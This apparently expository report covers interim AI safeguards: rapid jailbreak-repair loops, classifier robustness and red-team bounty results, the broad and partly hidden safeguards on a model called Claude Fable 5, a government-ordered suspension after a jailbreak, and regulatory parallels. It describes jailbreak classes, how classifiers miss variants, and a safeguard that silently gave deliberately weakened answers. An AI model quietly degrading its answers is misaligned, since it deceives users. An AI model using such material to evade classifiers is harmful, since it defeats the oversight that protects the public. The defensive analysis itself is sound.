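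Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. They also have to catch requests that look ordinary but concern a harmful subject the classifier wasn't trained on, such as help with gambling. To find these requests, the system measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations, and a person reviews any group that reaches 30 conversations. This detector would miss a new danger that appears in only a few conversations.

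After a person confirms a weakness, AI models use at least 30 examples of it to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject, the harmless examples, such as requests for material that discourages gambling, are deliberately similar to the harmful ones. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to block the whole subject. Another program checks the labels and favours examples that the current classifier gets wrong. Sangfor then retrains the classifier, trains it further if the result falls short, and deploys the new version.

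According to Ming and colleagues, the loop takes 16 to 24 hours for each new threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, and needs about two hours of human work. Over two months, the new system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These results come from the company's own product, and the clock seems to start when staff confirm a threat, so the figures don't show how long each threat went unnoticed.

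Retraining can also make a classifier worse at handling requests it used to classify correctly. Yang and colleagues built a small classifier that learned to detect most new attacks after a few updates. Afterwards it still scored 85% on familiar requests, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while Llama Guard scored 80%. Developers therefore need to repeat their old tests each time they retrain a classifier.

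### The Rapid Response study

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging AI safeguards partly by how quickly a developer can repair them. No known defence stopped every jailbreak, and attackers had publicly broken some of the best within hours of release. The researchers therefore asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

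Their benchmark used six jailbreak strategies and three AI models, each guarded by a classifier that read users' requests. The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples of a strategy, then tested it on new attacks using the same strategy, and then on variants it had not been given. They also measured how often the repaired system refused harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

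All five defences started by having an AI model write up to 1,000 variations on each strategy from the examples.

| Defence | What it does with the examples | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier | Best on familiar attacks and unseen variants |
| Regex | Writes text patterns and blocks requests that match | Very good on familiar attacks, much weaker on variants |
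| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Much weaker on variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar attacks before it checks a request | Loses less on variants than the two above |
| Defence prompt | Adds text to the request to neutralise the attack | Sometimes does better on variants than on familiar attacks |

With one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the repair, about 4 familiar ones and 64 variants would still succeed. More examples generally improved the defences further.

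The extra variations were responsible for much of this. Without them, familiar attacks and their variants still succeeded 12% of the time on average after guard fine-tuning, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variations. Using a more capable AI model to write the variations also helped guard fine-tuning, though less consistently.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, by margins that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but this result probably makes it look better than it is, because the researchers trained the guard partly on harmless requests from WildChat and adjusted its threshold to keep refusals close to their original level. A developer whose users ask different kinds of questions might see more false alarms.

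The variants are also an easier test than real attackers, because the researchers created them without seeing how the repaired classifier behaved. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may design attacks around it.

### How strong and costly classifiers have become

A fast repair is useful only if the classifier is hard to break and uses little enough compute to run on all traffic. Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of both for its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what content to allow and block. An AI model turns the rules into training examples. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

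Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers, offering up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got the model to answer all ten dangerous questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which those hours of human testing did not cover, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone.

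Further testing revealed new weaknesses in this design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate checks of requests and answers with a classifier that reads the two together. They then added a first stage to reduce the compute needed. In the final system, a probe checks all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute.

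| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test requests | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and fairly easy to verify, but the size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a nearly eightfold reduction. Their own measurement of the older system gives a reduction of only about a third.

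The gain in robustness is the least certain. The last row is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 test requests. Even if the final system were no better than the older one, testers would have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none in that many requests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in the 1,736 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

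### How much of the time a safeguard is open

Suppose a new weakness appears on average g days after the last repair and takes r days to close. The safeguard is then vulnerable for r ÷ (g + r) of the time. If g is 30 days, a 3-day repair leaves it vulnerable 3 ÷ 33 = about 9% of the time, and a 20-day repair leaves it vulnerable 20 ÷ 50 = 40% of the time.

The repair time has to include the days before anyone notices the weakness.

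| Illustrative case | Days unnoticed | Days to repair | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast repair | 0 | 3 | 9% |
| Slow repair | 0 | 20 | 40% |
| Fast repair, slow detection | 20 | 3 | 43% |
| Faster repair, slow detection | 20 | 1 | 41% |

If a weakness goes unnoticed for 20 days, cutting the repair time from three days to one makes almost no difference. A developer in that position should spend more on monitoring and on rewards for people who report weaknesses.

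Scheduled updates leave a delay. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a safeguard that searches for new public collections of jailbreaks at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly. If it searches monthly, about two weeks pass on average between a jailbreak's publication and the next search. The searches also can't find unpublished jailbreaks.

### Where fast repair is not enough

The Rapid Response experiments assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. In practice, misuse can look like ordinary work and go unnoticed. Peng and colleagues hope that most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to attackers'. If attackers use different methods, the developer will keep fixing weaknesses that pose little danger.

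Fast repair also works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer can learn from the first few. Suppose that each day the safeguard is open, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the weakness to cause a catastrophe. If repairs take 3 days, the safeguard is open for about 33 days a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 3%, compared with about 14% if repairs take 20 days. The faster repair removes most of the risk, but 3% a year would still be far too high for an event that could kill millions. A developer facing that danger needs other barriers, such as restricted access.

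A three-day repair also does more against someone who needs months of help from a model than against someone who needs a single answer.

An attacker can also find a jailbreak, keep it secret and use it only when the rest of the attack is ready. Until then the developer has no misuse to detect. An unrelated update may block the jailbreak, which gives developers a reason to update even when they know of no new attack. If each update had a 20% chance of blocking it, a saved jailbreak would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten updates. But a well-resourced attacker can save several jailbreaks and test them occasionally.

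### Switching safeguards on before the danger is proven

Developers can switch on a safeguard before they have shown that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its third level of protection, which included classifiers meant to block help with biological and other weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3, but could no longer rule it out.

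OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its first "High" rating for cyberattacks, in February 2026.

This caution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could cause 100 units of harm a month, and a classifier would prevent 80% of it. The classifier would then prevent 8 units a month on average, so it is worth using if its false alarms and other side effects do less harm than that. The developer can also narrow the classifier later, after gathering better evidence about the model and a record of which harmless requests the classifier blocks.

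### Claude Fable 5's broad safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that it knew were too broad. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. The user usually still got an answer, so a false alarm did less harm.

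Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that blocked many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and says the margin was much larger than in any earlier release. A minor jailbreak may only get a user answers to requests within the margin, which would do little harm. But a larger margin also means that legitimate users have more of their harmless requests blocked.

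Many of them complained. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (quoted in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside testing organisations could not fully evaluate the model because they could not readily tell which model had answered. On ProgramBench, one of their tests, the fallback rate was 100%.

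The strongest objections were to a safeguard that users could not see. If someone asked for help with advanced AI development, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said users had to be able to trust a tool to either do the job or refuse openly. Goldman reports that Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible.

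Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to update, because people who don't know that a classifier has flagged them can't report a false alarm. Secrecy does give attackers less information about what the classifier flags, but the lost feedback and trust seem more important when the safeguard mostly affects legitimate researchers.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on 7 August, almost two months after the release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually stay with Fable 5, while questions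 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

The company says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with a broad one let people use the model for other work while staff improved the safeguard. This seems a reasonable use of an interim safeguard, since its known fault was blocking too much. But the broad classifier left biologists without the model's main benefit to them, and drug developers were still waiting in August.

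The cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released in September, blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Anthropic attributes part of this drop to a policy change that lets users find software flaws with the model, though not write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much the classifier improved at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep records of their use for 30 days to find and study jailbreaks. Some customers objected to losing their privacy, and Anthropic later announced a system that keeps the records on computers the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no records kept, which probably makes slowly developing misuse in their accounts harder to detect.

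### The 18-day suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

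The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak. It later said that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The immediate cause of the suspension was a legal order, but the explanation of what prompted that order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor.

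Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws as the jailbroken model, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak added little danger. The company nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. Anthropic says government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

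The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the 18 days down to two weeks. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

Suspending the model was safer than an ordinary update because nobody could exploit the weakness while Anthropic repaired it, but it also stopped all legitimate use. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release a new model if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak. That seems right if other models offer the same help, but officials who had just received the report may not have known whether they did. The shutdown was also wider than the order required. Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans if it had been able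 to verify users' nationality.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protection as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added ability. An outside body should check the scores, as with safety cases.

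### Why open-weight models break the loop

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see the requests people send to their own copies, so it can't detect misuse. It can publish a better classifier, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the classifier. Publishing a safer version of the model doesn't change the copies people already have.

Even a slow update loop is much better than none. Suppose someone finds a serious weakness 30 days after release. If the model is hosted and the repair takes 3 days, the weakness is open for 3 of the first 33 days, or about 9% of the time. If the model is open-weight, the weakness stays open in every old copy for 335 of the first 365 days, or 92% of the year.

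Developers can try to build protection into the model itself by removing dangerous material from the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may be able to restore unlearned abilities with modest effort by retraining the model on a small set of examples. Filtering the training data also has limits, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in a request or through further training, and the model may work out dangerous methods from harmless material.

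The safeguards that an open-weight model is released with therefore have to be good enough for as long as anyone might want to misuse it. Before publishing, the developer should have testers retrain the model and remove any separate classifier, since attackers can do both. If the testers can restore a dangerous ability cheaply, the safeguard will have almost no effect in the long run. In that case, the developer should publish only if the benefits outweigh the harm that the model would add with no safeguards.

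A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still run an update loop for them. Sangfor's classifier, for example, is built on the open-weight model Qwen3. The loop protects against misuse by those customers but not by someone with a private copy. A developer that eventually wants to publish a model's weights could host the model first and use the loop to learn how people attack it. Any weakness the developer can't fix in the model itself during that time is a reason not to publish the weights.

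## Replacing or ending the interim measure

Regular updates can keep an interim safeguard working for years, and people may then forget that they meant to replace it. The safeguard also weakens the case for replacing it, because it leaves less harm for the complete solution to prevent. In the illustrative example for the break-even rule, the complete solution prevents 9 of the 10 units of harm a month, so it would be worth a cost equivalent to 5 units a month. If an interim safeguard already prevents 5 units, the complete solution prevents only 4 more and is no longer worth that cost.

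Stopping work on the complete solution may then be right, but only while the interim safeguard stays effective. If attackers learn to evade it and it prevents only 10% of the harm, the complete solution is worth 8 more units a month. By then the organisation may have disbanded the team that would have built it. The Marine Corps made a similar mistake in 2005, when it bought armoured Humvees and stopped processing the request for the MRAP.

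Emergency funds often pay for the purchase of an interim measure but not for later repairs and updates. The people who asked for the measure, those who bought it and those who use it may each assume that somebody else will decide when to end it.

### Urgent military equipment that nobody had to end

In March 2011 GAO reported on how the Pentagon managed urgent equipment from the first request to the final decision about its future. If troops will need the equipment permanently, the Pentagon should then move it into a regular programme with its own budget. If they will need it for a limited time, an interim sponsor should pay for it. Otherwise the Pentagon should drop it.

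The Joint Staff, the Navy and the Air Force had no rule on who was responsible for this decision. GAO listed only nine of the 31 bodies that handled urgent needs as having a role in it. The MRAP task force was not among them, though it had received more than half of the $76.9 billion that GAO could trace to urgent needs between 2005 and 2010.

Some parts of the military did set deadlines. Special Operations Command checked after one year whether troops still needed an item and, if so, where the money would come from. The Pentagon's organisation for countering roadside bombs had two years to hand each item over or end it. The Army's process covered only equipment that somebody had nominated, so anything else could stay in use without a decision.

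Tracking was also poor. More than a third of the bodies did not collect or pass on the information that the tracking databases needed. One programme office measured how ready its equipment was for use but did not enter the results, because it thought the database managers would collect them. The managers of the joint database relied on other offices to enter their own data.

Most of the organizations GAO surveyed did not collect all the information they needed to judge whether their equipment worked. The Army and the Marine Corps had each developed a mine roller, which a vehicle pushes ahead of it to set off bombs. Officials disagreed about which was better, and the Pentagon had not tested one against the other, so it had little basis for dropping either.

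GAO found that rules and data were missing, but it did not count how many items the military had kept too long, so the effect of these gaps is unknown. The Pentagon agreed to write a common policy and put a senior official in charge.

### What to decide before the measure goes into use

Organizations should plan the end of an interim safeguard before they start using it, while the need for something better is still obvious. The plan should name an owner with the power to change or end the measure, set an expiry date, and list events that would force an earlier review, such as a new kind of attack. It should also reserve staff and money for the complete solution and set criteria for withdrawing the interim one.

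What happens on the expiry date depends on who controls exposure to the threat. An army can't take armour off its vehicles just because a date has passed, since the crews would still face bombs. The date can only force a senior official to make and sign a decision. An AI developer, however, can let its permission to offer the model expire and leave the safeguard switched on. If the complete safeguard is late, fewer people get access to the model.

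A withdrawal test should compare the harm the interim safeguard still prevents with the harm it causes. Suppose the complete solution prevents all but 1 of the 10 units of harm a month. If the interim safeguard would catch half of what the complete one misses, it prevents another 0.5 units. If its false alarms and other side effects cause 1 unit of harm, the owner should remove it. The case for removing it is stronger if both safeguards miss the same attacks, because the interim one then prevents no additional harm.

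Removing the interim safeguard on the day its replacement arrives can be a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the replacement does not work at all in its first month. If the interim safeguard prevents 5 units of harm in that case and 0.5 units otherwise, it prevents an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 units that month. This is more than the 1 unit it costs, so the owner should run both until the replacement has been shown to work.

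### Drugs approved before the final evidence

US drug regulation has the longest record of granting early approval on condition that better evidence follows. Under **accelerated approval**, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The maker must then usually run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

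Many of these trials run late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date. The trials for four of those 35 were five to almost twelve years late.

Trials that finish don't always confirm the benefit. Liu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Makers had withdrawn 10, and the FDA had given 29 full approval. At least nine uses therefore won full approval without that evidence, often because the drug again improved an early sign. A withdrawal test can be too easy to pass if it uses the same weak measure as the first approval.

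Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow a withdrawal can be. The FDA approved it in February 2011. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those who took the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who took a placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The maker announced in March 2019 that the trial had failed but contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

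Approval had also made the trial harder to run. American doctors were already prescribing Makena, so few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, and most of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The maker then argued that the result might not apply to American women.

Congress reformed the system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. The equivalent for AI would be to have a team working on the complete safeguard before the model's release.

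### How emergency authorisations end

An emergency use authorisation is easier to end than an accelerated approval. It stops when the health secretary ends the declaration that allows emergency use, or when the FDA revokes it because the product no longer meets the standard or poses a danger. The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorisation after 79 days, whereas Makena, which had accelerated approval, stayed on sale for four years after its failed trial.

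The law gives an authorisation no fixed expiry date. The US public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but the authorisations continued because they depended on a separate declaration. A planner who writes "until the emergency is over" should therefore say who declares it over.

The law also lets a patient who began treatment under an authorisation continue after it ends if their doctor finds this necessary. The health secretary must give notice before ending a declaration, so that makers have time to deal with remaining stock. An AI developer that narrows access to a model could similarly give a hospital that depends on it a few weeks to switch.

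### The EU's postponed rules

Lawmakers face the same choice between a rule that is ready now and a better one that comes later. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loans. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that a law postponing them came into force only six days before that date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (a delay of 16 months) and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, such as medical devices (a delay of a year).

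The case for waiting is that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act sets broad goals, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific steps. Companies that guessed at the requirements might have spent money on measures that the standards later made useless. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, says that late standards and national arrangements made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, insisted that the EU was not backing down from the rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

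The case against the delay is that people who apply for jobs or loans go without the protection in the meantime, and some may never get it. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explained before the law passed that a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its maker significantly changes it, although systems meant for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said this gave companies a reason to sell their riskiest systems early.

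The exemption is a bigger problem than the delay. Waiting 16 months for better rules may be worthwhile if those rules then protect everyone, but a company that sells a system in November 2027 could avoid them for as long as it leaves the system largely unchanged. Lawmakers could have required older systems to comply within, say, two years of the standards appearing. They could also have applied the simplest duties first, such as keeping records and naming a person responsible for each system.

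The Commission's original proposal had both a trigger and a final date. According to the law firm CMS, the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. If the Commission had confirmed this in December 2026, people would have been protected by June 2027. The adopted law has only fixed dates, which lets companies plan with more certainty but rules out an earlier start. Lawmakers could still postpone the duties again if the standards are late.

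The same law also banned AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban does not depend on standards and can keep up with the threat. According to the law's explanatory text, a provider whose system could foreseeably make such images needs safeguards that match the state of the art. If users get around those safeguards, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct them. This duty gets stricter as safeguards improve, without a new law.

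### From company promises to law

AI companies' own safety policies are interim measures too. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. He suggested that critics pay less attention to gaps in rigour and more to how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. But a revision can weaken a policy, as when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so critics also need to check whether each revision strengthens or weakens the policy.

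On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a common set of promises for the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

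The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose a lenient one. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves. If the accord makes the public feel safer, it may reduce the pressure for such a law.

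Amodei's November 2026 outline would make many of these practices mandatory. The table draws on Mathur and on Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | Voluntary practice in 2026 | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies follow their own frameworks | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and reports of serious incidents |
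| Outside testing | The accord asks for an auditor of the company's choice | Tests by a government agency or licensed testers, and regulators who can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic gives outside evaluators access like an employee's | The same access at every frontier company, similar to bank supervision |
| Limit on AI building its successors | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
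| Control of pace | Anthropic delayed one training run | No training or release above set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety |

The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei would let a qualified agency set the levels of ability in the last row, and he suggests no numbers. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

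Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company might not make permanent, and he says voluntary action is not enough because one careless company could endanger everyone. In September he had said that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The wait for a law could be long. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). If a US law also took seven years, counting from Amodei's outline, it would take full effect in 2033.

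### Objections to the outline

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says such rules favour the largest companies because they can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict.

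The outline exempts smaller companies, so most start-ups would face no new costs. The objection is stronger for a start-up that grows into a frontier company, because it would then have to meet requirements designed around its established rivals. Le Pogam's point about officials holds for companies of any size. A law could require regulators to publish their reasons for blocking a model and let companies appeal the decision.

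Other critics think the outline is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, says nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A rough calculation supports his claim. In the earlier example, where a new model every three months makes research 20% faster, waiting 60 to 90 days would slow research by about 11% to 17%, compared with less than 3% for Anthropic's 14 days. The wait would give evaluators useful time to study each model, but research would still speed up by 20% with each new model, only up to three months later.

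Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right, the tests and thresholds in the outline could give false assurance, though embedded evaluators might still notice dangers that a formal test misses.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. To test this, Bullock proposes writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic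 to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. The pause would delay the exposure until the complete solution is ready, but it would also forgo whatever benefits the new models would have brought. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. That may improve the prospects for new AI laws, though Trump could still veto them.

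### An expiry clause for an AI safeguard

A company can set an end date for its own interim safeguards without waiting for a law. The clause below is an example with invented dates and numbers. It covers a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests to a hosted model released on 1 March 2027.

| Item | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of safeguards, who can restrict access to the model without anyone's approval |
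| Expiry date | Permission to offer the model to the public with this classifier ends on 31 August 2027. After that only vetted users have access until the replacement passes its test. The board's safety committee can grant one extension of up to 30 days and must publish its reasons |
| Earlier review | The owner decides within five working days whether to restrict access if expert testers find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, the model gains a major new ability, or the classifier blocks more than 2% of harmless biology requests |
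| Path to the complete solution | Six engineers and a fixed computing budget until the replacement is in use. If the company moves any of them to other work, the expiry date comes forward by 30 days |
| Withdrawal test | The replacement catches at least as many dangerous requests as the classifier, on both old and new attacks, and blocks fewer harmless ones. An outside evaluator confirms the result after the two have run together for 30 days |

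Suppose that on Monday 12 July testers find a universal jailbreak in 15 hours. The owner has until 19 July to decide. The owner limits biology requests to vetted users while the team repairs the classifier. Ordinary users regain access after the repair, which takes four days.

In August the team reports that the replacement will not be ready to run alongside the classifier until 20 September. The 30-day comparison would then end on 20 October, but public access can continue only until 30 September, even with an extension. The company would have to restrict the model to vetted users for about three weeks, or longer if the replacement fails its test. The sales team knows this in August, so it has a reason to help the engineers finish sooner.
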